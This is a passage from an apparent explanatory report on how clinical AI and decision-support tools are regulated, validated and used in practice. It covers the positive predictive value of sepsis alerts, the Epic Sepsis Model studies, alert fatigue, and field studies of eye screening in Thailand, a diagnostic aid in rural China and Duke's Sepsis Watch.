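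Guidance specific to AI remains unfinished. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers the user interface as well as data and risk management (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The agency later listed it among the documents it planned to finalise. In October 2026 AI guidance was again among its priorities (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

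### European duties and dates

European law has no matching exemption for advice that a clinician can check, so a tool exempt from the US rules may still be a device in the European Union. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, taking account of the device's ergonomics, where it will be used, and its users' knowledge and training. Manufacturers must also evaluate the device clinically, but for most software they can do this without a new study in live care if other clinical data are sufficient.

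The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, which covers most decision-support software that counts as a device. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals, to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the systems operate.

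These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, gives the new date for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

Article 14 comes closer than the US criteria to addressing whether users reject wrong advice, because it covers the ability to override the output and the danger of relying on it too much. But it requires providers to make good oversight possible, which a provider could show with a button for rejecting advice and a manual that explains automation bias. The Act does not require a field study of whether nurses reject the advice when it is wrong, though providers may choose to test in real-world conditions.

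### Hospitals as the last check

When a tool reaches a hospital without having been tested in live care, the hospital is the last organisation that could test it before it affects patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 American Hospital Association survey used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals that were part of a larger system, had high operating margins or developed their own models were more likely to check.

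The survey relies on hospitals' own reports, and the shares may have changed since 2023. More importantly, a hospital can check accuracy and bias without asking any nurses to use the tool. The difference between richer and poorer hospitals also suggests that money and skilled staff matter. A test with users needs more of both than a calculation on stored records.

Purchasing can make the decision even less visible. In the same survey, 79% of the hospitals with predictive models used some from the supplier of their electronic health record. A model that comes with the hospital's existing software may not go through a separate purchase, when someone could ask for evidence from users. Cost can also discourage testing, because one hospital pays the whole bill for testing a product with its staff, while every other customer can read the published results for free. Those results may not fully apply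 to another ward, but the supplier could still use them to see which parts of the screen confuse people.

Public bodies can ask for such evidence on behalf of many buyers. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and technologies for the health service, has a framework of evidence standards for digital tools. According to Evans and colleagues, developers should show under this framework that relevant professionals took part in design, development or testing, or that they support the tool's use. A company could therefore meet this standard with statements of support from doctors who have never used the finished product.

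Models that hospitals build for themselves raise a separate problem because they have no outside supplier. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create rules specifically for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that the government should neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan. Such hospitals are well placed to test with users because the developers and clinicians work for the same employer.

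### The case for lighter testing

Not every tool needs a long study. A reminder about a missed vaccination can annoy a doctor but is unlikely to hurt anyone, and a health system that spent months testing it would have less money to test a sepsis alarm. The FDA already takes this approach in its human-factors policy. A new single-use blade for drawing a drop of blood has critical tasks, but a company need not submit new test results if the design is simple and familiar.

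It is hard to decide which tools are low-risk because risk depends on how a tool is used. In the FDA's example, a cardiovascular risk calculation falls under the agency's oversight if it concerns the next 24 hours rather than a longer period. A doctor could also use a long-term risk score to decide whom to see first that day, which the developer did not intend. Light testing can still involve users. Kwong and colleagues timed users of their kidney application, and a developer could do the same for a simple tool in an afternoon.

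Another argument for testing only the model is that a company may release a new version before a field study of the old one is complete. The FDA made such updates easier with guidance it completed in August 2025, described in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (*National Law Review*, 2025). A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that lists the intended changes and explains how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

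Requiring a new user study for each update would undermine such plans. But much of what a field study finds does not depend on the model's version. If no nurse on the night shift is free to respond to an alert, a more accurate model will not solve the problem. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat user testing when an update changes what clinicians see or how often they see it.

Delaying a useful tool can also harm patients who would have benefited from it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) responds to an FDA discussion paper seeking views on how to regulate devices based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The Chamber warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. It represents device makers and AI developers, who would bear much of the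 cost of extra testing, but it still wants regulators to consider how health care providers use these tools in complex clinical workflows. It also supports requiring more evidence for devices that act more independently or whose errors would be more serious. RAPS reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with competing advice.

The harm done by delaying a tool depends on how likely it is to help clinicians once they have it, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. If most accurate models worked well in practice, months of testing would mainly hold back good products, but if many failed, early release would expose patients and staff to tools that waste time or mislead. Sokol and colleagues add that a modest tool that doctors adopt can do more good than a powerful one that remains a research project. On that view, a test that leads to a more usable design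 delays the benefit but also increases it.

Access and testing can also overlap. The UK's device regulator has proposed letting patients use some innovative devices before approval, according to Evans and colleagues. A hospital could do something similar with a tool already on sale by introducing it one ward at a time. The first wards would get the tool without waiting for a full trial, and staff there could record response times, overrides and complaints before the hospital extended it to the rest.

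## How an accurate model produces too many false alerts

A hospital can confirm a model's AUROC on its own patients and still be surprised by the number of alerts that staff receive. Most patients do not have the condition that the tool looks for, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. The workload also depends on the threshold, how often the tool repeats an alert for the same patient, and whether the clinician already suspects the condition, none of which the AUROC reflects.

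### How common the condition is

Suppose a hospital uses a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients. If 5% of them have the condition, 50 are ill and 950 are not. The tool correctly flags 80% of the 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the 950. The table shows the results when 5% have the condition and when only 1% do.

| Patients with the condition | Ill | Not ill | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
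|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 950 | 40 | 95 | 40/135 = 30% |
| 1% | 10 | 990 | 8 | 99 | 8/107 = 7% |

The same calculation works for any tool:

PPV = (sensitivity × frequency) / (sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency))

The numerator is the share of all patients who are ill and flagged. The denominator adds the patients who are flagged but not ill. Dividing true alerts by false ones gives a simpler version:

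odds after an alert = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

An alert from a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity multiplies the odds that a patient is ill by 8 (0.8/0.1). If 5% of patients are ill, an alert raises the odds from 1:19 to 8:19, but if 1% are ill, it raises them only from 1:99 to 8:99. For half the alerts to be correct at 1% frequency, the tool would need a specificity of 99.2% with the same sensitivity.

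The AUROC can be identical in both rows because it does not depend on how common the condition is. It can even rise while the PPV falls, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model silently on 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US. Under Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, the AUROC was 0.89 and the PPV at a balanced threshold was 11%. Under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 1.2% of encounters involved sepsis, the AUROC was 0.94 and the PPV was 7%.

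In practice the AUROC often changes too, because a hospital with more sepsis usually has sicker patients, who are harder to tell apart. Among emergency patients whom triage staff put in the most urgent category, 18% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.74. In a much less urgent category, 0.1% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.95. A tool can therefore have its highest AUROC among the patients for whom its alerts are least likely to be right.

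### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold removes false alerts, but also some true ones. At a score of 9 out of 100, the model at Mass General Brigham caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all encounters, about nine for each true case. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 20% of flagged encounters were true cases. That share never exceeded 50% at any threshold, even at scores few patients reached.

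Whether 11% is too low depends on how much work an alert creates for staff and whether it interrupts them. If checking a flagged patient took ten minutes, staff using the lower threshold would spend about 35 hours per 1,000 encounters to reach about 24 patients with sepsis. A hospital might well accept an hour and a half of checking per sepsis case if a dedicated nurse worked through a list. The same alerts would be harder to justify as pop-ups that interrupt a doctor who is prescribing for another patient.

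Some hospitals have chosen an alert threshold to limit demands on clinicians' attention. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier rule-based alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. To avoid alert fatigue with its new model, the team chose a cut-off aimed at 80% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of about 7%. Sensitivity was slightly below target at 76%, but the false-positive rate was lower than planned.

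### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%), and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

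At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Of these, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%). Clinicians who evaluated each patient only at the first alert would have had to see eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic objected that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. But the model already missed two-thirds of cases at that threshold, and a higher one would have missed more.

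The larger disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was not the clinically useful one.

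In the Michigan data, the model caught 843 patients with sepsis, of whom 183 had not received antibiotics in time. An alert could have told a doctor something new in those 183 cases, which made up 2.6% of all flagged hospitalisations. The other 660 patients were treated promptly, so an alert had much less to add. Sixty per cent of the patients whom the model missed also received timely antibiotics.

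Kamran and colleagues at the University of Michigan later examined whether the model had been picking up doctors' suspicions from the record. A blood culture or an antibiotic order is a strong sign of sepsis, but doctors order these only because they already suspect an infection. Dutta and colleagues report that when Kamran's team kept only the predictions made before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* (2024) that some of the model's input data encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

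### What changed in the second version

Version 2 followed in 2022. Epic replaced a fixed-weight regression formula with a large ensemble of decision trees, trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and let each hospital retrain it on local records.

In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the four health systems switched their alerts to the new version and kept the old one running silently, so both scored the same patients. Across the sites, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the PPV rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. The new version was also better at identifying cases before clinicians acted. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers moved the target earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. It flagged the cases it caught a median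 of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

These figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the score during that hour if no count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The definition of sepsis also requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help a patient meet the definition, which makes the alert look correct. However, sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the sites switched versions.

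Retraining is optional, and Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without it in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The study covered 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston, and the scores were hidden from staff. The table compares the four evaluations, counting each hospital stay once. The shares flagged in the second and fourth rows are calculated from the published rates.

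| Evaluation | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | Stays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% | 18% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems, 2026 | 2, retrained locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% | 5–19% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | 2, retrained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% | 21% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | 2, not retrained | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% | 14% |

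The first two rows both cover Michigan, where the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.82 but the results improved less for staff than that suggests. Sensitivity rose from 33% to 60%, while the PPV moved only from 12% to 13% and the share of stays flagged from 18% to 19%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and found it at different rates, but in both, nurses would have found most of the alerts wrong.

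### Repeated alerts for one patient

Counting each stay once understates how many alerts staff see, because the model scores each patient 96 times a day. In the 2021 Michigan data, clinicians who re-evaluated a patient every time the score crossed the threshold would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis occurring in the next four hours. For version 2, Wong and colleagues put the equivalent figure at 24 to 69, depending on the site.

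Tuttle and colleagues measured the difference on the same patients. With each stay counted once, there were six false alerts for every true one. They then took the highest score from each two-hour period, hour by hour, and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts rose to 24 for every true one.

Two features of the usual method make the model look better than it is. For patients who develop sepsis, the method uses only the scores from the hours just before onset and ignores false alarms from earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days in this study, so the model has less time to flag them wrongly. The fall to 0.62 is probably larger than most hospitals would see. The locally retrained model at Mass General Brigham scored 0.84 over the same eight-hour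 horizon, though its researchers combined the scores differently.

One remedy is to silence the alert for some hours after it first fires. At the four health systems, a simulated eight-hour silence substantially cut the number of alerts, but those that remained were no more likely to be right. In the Boston data, silencing reduced the model's AUROC to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often triggered a false alert early in their stay, so the alert was silenced when a warning would have been useful. A hospital that uses a silencing rule but tests its model without it is therefore not testing the system its staff will use.

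### How often clinicians override alerts

Most measurements of overrides come from older, rule-based alerts about prescriptions. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46% and 96%. The range is wide partly because the alerts differ so much. Some warn of a recorded allergy, while others warn of an interaction between two drugs or a dose too high for a patient with weak kidneys.

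A single override takes little time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where pop-up alerts appeared 53,106 times a month on the wards and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is less than five seconds per alert, which is hardly enough to reconsider a treatment. In the survey in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 55% admitted dismissing them unread.

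### Whether more alerts mean less attention

Alert fatigue could arise in at least two ways. Clinicians may be unable to pick out the useful alerts when too many arrive at once, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen for months. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013.

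The results favoured overload as the explanation. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower, in relative terms, for each additional reminder per appointment. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per appointment and about 10% with two more. Acceptance fell by 10%, also in relative terms, for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

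The evidence for gradual habituation was much weaker. Only one of six newly introduced reminders peaked early and then declined. It was for flu vaccination, and the decline was possibly because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But the sample was small, and the same paper cites a study in which responses to alerts for recruiting patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

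A more recent trial, of pop-ups encouraging doctors to stop unnecessary drugs, also suggests that overload makes doctors less responsive. Each extra pop-up in an appointment roughly halved the odds that the doctor would act on the advice, according to *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*. Doctors acted on fewer than 1% of the pop-ups to begin with.

Neither study randomly varied the number of alerts. Patients with many illnesses trigger more alerts, and their doctors have more good reasons to decline them. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for this, but the adjustment may not have removed all of its influence. They also cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although overload remains a plausible explanation for part of it.

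Removing alerts is the more direct test, but the results are easy to misread. After one hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Some of that fall is automatic, because deleting alerts that everyone overrides lowers the average even if nobody pays more attention to the rest. The physicians' survey was paired with the removal of about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. This suggests that the deleted alerts had little effect, but not that doctors read the remaining ones more carefully.

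Asking clinicians whether they feel fatigued can also mislead. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants reported less fatigue from poor-quality alerts because they had stopped relying on them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of bedside monitoring rather than decision support, describes nurses ignoring alarms that could have indicated deterioration, and staff sometimes disabling them.

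### Why many overrides are correct

A high override rate can reflect sound judgement rather than carelessness. If 13% of sepsis alerts are correct, as at Michigan, a doctor with perfect judgement would dismiss 87 out of every 100. If staff dismissed far fewer, they would be acting on false alarms, which would probably lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the PPV and checking which alerts clinicians dismissed.

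A prescription alert can also be accurate but not relevant to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before, but only 4% of the rest. A prescriber would reasonably consider past tolerance, although it doesn't guarantee future safety.

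Clinicians may also override an alert because they are not ready to act on it yet. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason, given 283 times, was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. This is sensible before changing a prescription, but the system logged it in the same way as a refusal.

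According to Poly and colleagues, reviewers who checked alert overrides against patients' charts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The range was 63% to 100% for drug-allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. The figures can't be pooled into a typical rate because the reviewers' criteria differed between studies.

Clinicians who are used to dismissing alerts can also dismiss a correct one. In the New York clinics, clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, whether or not anything had changed. Only five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues examined patient harm, and all five found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

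## When advice does not fit the clinical work

Even a correct alert may not help anyone. Suppose a tool rightly predicts that a patient is developing sepsis. The prediction is of little use if any of the following is true:

- The doctor ordered antibiotics half an hour before it appeared.
- It goes to a nurse who cannot prescribe antibiotics and cannot reach the doctor.
- Staff have to copy a dozen readings from another system before the tool will run.
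- The model needs a blood test that the clinic cannot perform.
- The tool recommends a treatment that the clinic does not stock or the patient cannot afford.

Retrospective validation misses most of these problems, but field researchers have found all of them in tools that clinics and hospitals were using.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Most of the patients lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work. In 2013 the health ministry set up a national screening programme that aimed to examine at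 least 60% of diabetic patients in each region.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how eye screening worked before Google introduced an AI system. A nurse photographed the back of each eye. Most nurses felt able to tell whether a photograph showed disease but not how severe it was, so an ophthalmologist, usually elsewhere, decided who needed an examination. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the answers typically came back one to two weeks later. For photographs that looked abnormal, some nurses used instant messaging, which usually brought an answer within days and sometimes hours. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) gives the wait as up to 10 weeks, which may include the time photographs waited to be sent in a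 batch.

Google's system could in principle grade a photograph in less than 10 minutes, with an accuracy above 90%. Emma Beede, a user experience researcher at Google, and her colleagues visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months to watch nurses at work and interview them. The nurses hoped that using the system would improve their own grading. Several also wanted results to show doctors at the clinic, who sometimes dismissed the nurses' assessments.

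The main obstacle was image quality. The model had learned from high-quality scans, and Google set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Under the study's original rules, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. For some patients this meant missing work or finding transport. Nurses tried to retake or edit the rejected photographs, sometimes without success.

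Rejecting blurred images is a sensible precaution, since a wrong grade could leave a patient with untreated disease. But patients whose images were rejected still needed an answer, and the strict standard left them and the nurses with the extra work of getting one.

The internet connection caused further delays because the system had to upload each photograph to a remote server. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours. Nurses in the programme were used to photographing dozens of patients an hour.

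*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed the procedure for rejected images. Eye specialists began to review each one alongside the patient's medical records, and patients were no longer referred automatically. This reduced unnecessary journeys without requiring a better model.

When the system worked, it helped nurses identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients cared more about how the visit went than about whether a person or a machine read their photographs.

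### What the accuracy study could and could not measure

The fieldwork ran alongside a prospective study of the system's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results from nine primary care sites in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The researchers screened 7,940 patients for inclusion and analysed 7,651. A panel of US-certified retina specialists set the reference grades.

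For disease severe enough to threaten sight, the system's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked the same images. Specificity was about 95% for both.

These results are compatible with the fieldwork because the accuracy study measured whether the grades were right, while the fieldwork examined how hard it was to obtain a grade and what happened to patients who did not get one. Rejecting poor images can raise a system's measured accuracy if researchers leave those images out of the calculation, because blurred photographs are the hardest to grade.

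| Question | Fieldwork in 11 clinics | Accuracy study at nine sites |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system grade eyes correctly? | Not measured | Yes, about as well as specialists or better |
| What makes it hard to get a usable result? | Observed directly: poor light, a fast pace and slow uploads | Discussed, but with no tested solution |
| What does a referral involve for patients? | Travel, missed work and anxiety | Counted referrals: 31.5% of patients |
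| Do more patients attend their referral? | Not measured | Not shown |
| Do fewer people lose their sight? | Not measured | Not measured |

The 31.5% covers patients referred for eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight, so it does not mean that nearly a third of patients had retinopathy. Many of those referred would have had a long journey to see a specialist.

Specialists checked every image during the accuracy study as a safety measure. In ordinary use, the programme might rely on its existing graders instead. In their commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that these graders are not retina specialists, so a combined human and AI service might have a lower specificity than the study found. They also consider some expected benefits unproven, such as higher referral attendance when patients receive their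 results on the spot. Patients who attend may still find that the local health system cannot treat them.

The fieldwork had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the average patient waited less than before. The researchers also worked for the company that made the system, but they published findings unfavourable to it, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated the problems.

### A tool designed for longer consultations

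The Thai system needed only photographs, but a tool that suggests diagnoses needs the patient's symptoms and history. In early 2019, the 18 first-tier clinics in Pinggu, a rural area of Beijing, received Brilliant Doctor, a tool that suggests diagnoses, tests and treatments. First-tier clinics are the lowest level of China's health system, and rural patients must visit one before they can go to a larger hospital. For *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) spent 10 days observing work at six of the clinics and interviewed 22 clinicians, about six months after the launch. The researchers had no connection with the developer.

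Brilliant Doctor opened in a window beside the patient's electronic record and listed possible diagnoses, each with a percentage. For a patient with chest pain, it might give a heart attack a 54% probability and gastritis 3%. Doctors could either type notes into the record as usual, with the suggestions changing as they added information, or click through about 50 questions on symptoms, medical history, diet and mood. The questions followed the reasoning taught in medical textbooks, and the system filled in the record automatically at the end.

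The question method, which the designers had added to save time, took at least 10 minutes. A doctor at these clinics typically saw 75 patients a day, which would take at least twelve and a half hours at that speed. Actual visits lasted two to four minutes, often with other patients in the room asking questions. Doctors rarely used the tool, and when they did, they typed their notes and avoided the questions.

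Even the quicker method did not match how the doctors worked. The designers assumed that a doctor would ask about symptoms, record them, reach a diagnosis and then choose a treatment, with the tool assisting after each step. But the doctors did several of these things at once. They had usually decided on the diagnosis by the time they finished typing the symptoms, so suggestions based on those symptoms would tend to arrive too late.

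Many visits did not need a diagnosis. Clinicians estimated that about 80% of patients came for a repeat prescription or a hospital referral. For these visits, doctors opened a template they had prepared in the record system, which was faster than entering the history the tool required.

Doctors could not follow some of the tool's advice. The clinics could do blood tests, urine tests and heart tracings, but none had a CT scanner. One doctor described a patient with a history of bronchitis who was short of breath and might have pneumonia. The doctor agreed that the patient needed the kind of test the tool would suggest, but could only refer him to a hospital. The tool was not connected to the pharmacy's system, so it also recommended medicines that the pharmacy did not have. Doctors kept handwritten lists of what was in stock that week.

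Price and regulations also limited how useful the tool was. It did not consider a patient's income or insurance, although many patients were poor and doctors routinely discussed costs with them before prescribing. First-tier clinicians could officially diagnose only some conditions. A doctor who suspected hypertension had to record "high blood pressure" and send the patient elsewhere for confirmation, even if the tool had correctly suggested hypertension.

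Besides fitting poorly with the work, the tool sometimes gave a wrong first suggestion, partly because it did not receive laboratory results and doctors had no time to enter full histories. The tool covered few surgical problems, and on some screens its window hid the button for saving the record. One clinician said that nobody had trained the staff to use it.

Even so, most of the clinicians said the tool already helped with parts of their work. They often used its search function to look up medicines instead of checking notes pinned to the wall or calling the pharmacy. They valued warnings about drugs that should not be combined, and they used the suggested diagnoses to check their own or to consider a disease they seldom saw. One doctor read similar cases from leading hospitals to learn, even when he had no patient with him. None of these uses required a doctor to answer 50 questions during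 a visit. Reporting a single adoption rate for the whole product would hide the difference between the search function and the questionnaire.

The findings come from the six clinics that agreed to take part, and the head of each clinic helped recruit participants. The researchers observed and interviewed clinicians but did not report how many times the clinicians used each feature. The mismatch in time is still hard to dispute, because it follows from the number of patients and the length of the questionnaire.

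### Putting a prediction where doctors will see it

Doctors who make a decision away from a computer may never see a tool's advice. In *Unremarkable AI*, Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) tried to solve this problem for decisions about ventricular assist devices, implanted pumps that support a failing heart. Many patients die soon after the operation, so a model that predicts survival might help doctors identify those who would benefit.

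Earlier research at three hospitals had found little demand for such a tool. Doctors considered most cases straightforward, and they made decisions on ward rounds, in corridors and at team meetings, rarely in front of a computer. Nurse practitioners and coordinators used the computers but had little influence on the decision.

One hospital had already tried a prediction model validated in five randomised trials. A nurse practitioner typed in the data for every patient the team discussed. The hospital stopped using the model after a year because two journal articles reported that its probabilities were badly wrong, and staff did not think the result justified the typing. Clinicians never used four other prediction models in the hospital's record system because each needed manual data entry.

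Yang and colleagues designed software that takes data from the patient's record and prepares the slide for the weekly meeting where the whole team discusses candidates for a heart pump. A small chart in the top right corner shows the patient's predicted survival and the most likely causes of death. If the prediction matched the team's view, they could ignore it. If it did not, everyone would see the disagreement, and a junior member could point to the chart without personally contradicting a surgeon.

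The researchers interviewed 17 heart-pump clinicians at three US hospitals and presented the slide at meetings in two hospitals. None of the interviewees objected to seeing a prediction in the meeting. Nurse practitioners and coordinators welcomed the automatic slides because preparing them by hand took time. They also thought a slide would give more weight to their concerns about life after the operation, which doctors often overlooked.

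The study could not show whether the chart would change any decisions. The hospitals did not allow slides about current patients, so the researchers used invented cases that combined details of former patients. Clinicians said they could not judge a patient they had never met, and a long silence followed each presentation. Some took a poor survival estimate to mean that a pump would be futile, while others took the same estimate as a reason to operate immediately.

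The chart gave the expected survival if surgeons implanted the pump "now", but they almost never operated on the day of the meeting. Clinicians asked whether 21 days of predicted survival started that day or after the operation. The chart also did not account for how health insurers and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, compare a surgical team's death rate with the expected rate. One surgeon said that after several poor outcomes the team had to take lower-risk patients for a while, a pressure that even a perfect survival prediction would not remove.

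Showing the model's chart on a slide was convenient, but clinicians also wanted evidence that the model worked. When they learned that it had not been tested in rigorous clinical trials, they suggested that the researchers were wasting their time. At one hospital, most people sat too far from the screen to read the chart, so the team would have had to include it in the printed notes.

### Nurses as the link between model and doctor

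When Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch in November 2018, it relied on rapid response nurses, who deal with emergencies throughout the hospital, to deliver the model's output. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) explain in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that the team chose this approach because earlier automatic alerts at Duke had tired staff without improving outcomes.

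Every hour, the model estimated whether each adult in the emergency department would develop sepsis in the next four hours. A nurse saw the patients on a tablet as coloured cards, black for those who already met the criteria for sepsis and red for those at high risk. For each black or red card, the nurse read the patient's record and phoned the senior emergency doctor on duty. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse checked that staff completed the recommended tests and treatment on time. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another 7 were at high risk. The team had considered this workload when setting the threshold.

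Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven of the doctors and eight of the nurses a few months after the launch of Sepsis Watch. The nurses liked the application and thought it accurate, but the doctors were less convinced. One doctor said that every blood culture order brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, after the doctor had already considered an infection. The model's inputs included tests and treatments that doctors had ordered, a weakness also suspected in the first Epic model. Doctors also found the calls disruptive, especially when they contained nothing new.

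Some information went to the wrong person. At first, the nurses phoned a charge nurse, who managed new arrivals and was supposed to pass on reminders about unfinished treatment. The team soon told the callers to phone the patient's bedside nurse instead, who would give the antibiotic. The senior doctors similarly complained that they had to find the junior doctor and the nurse caring for the patient to pass on what they had heard.

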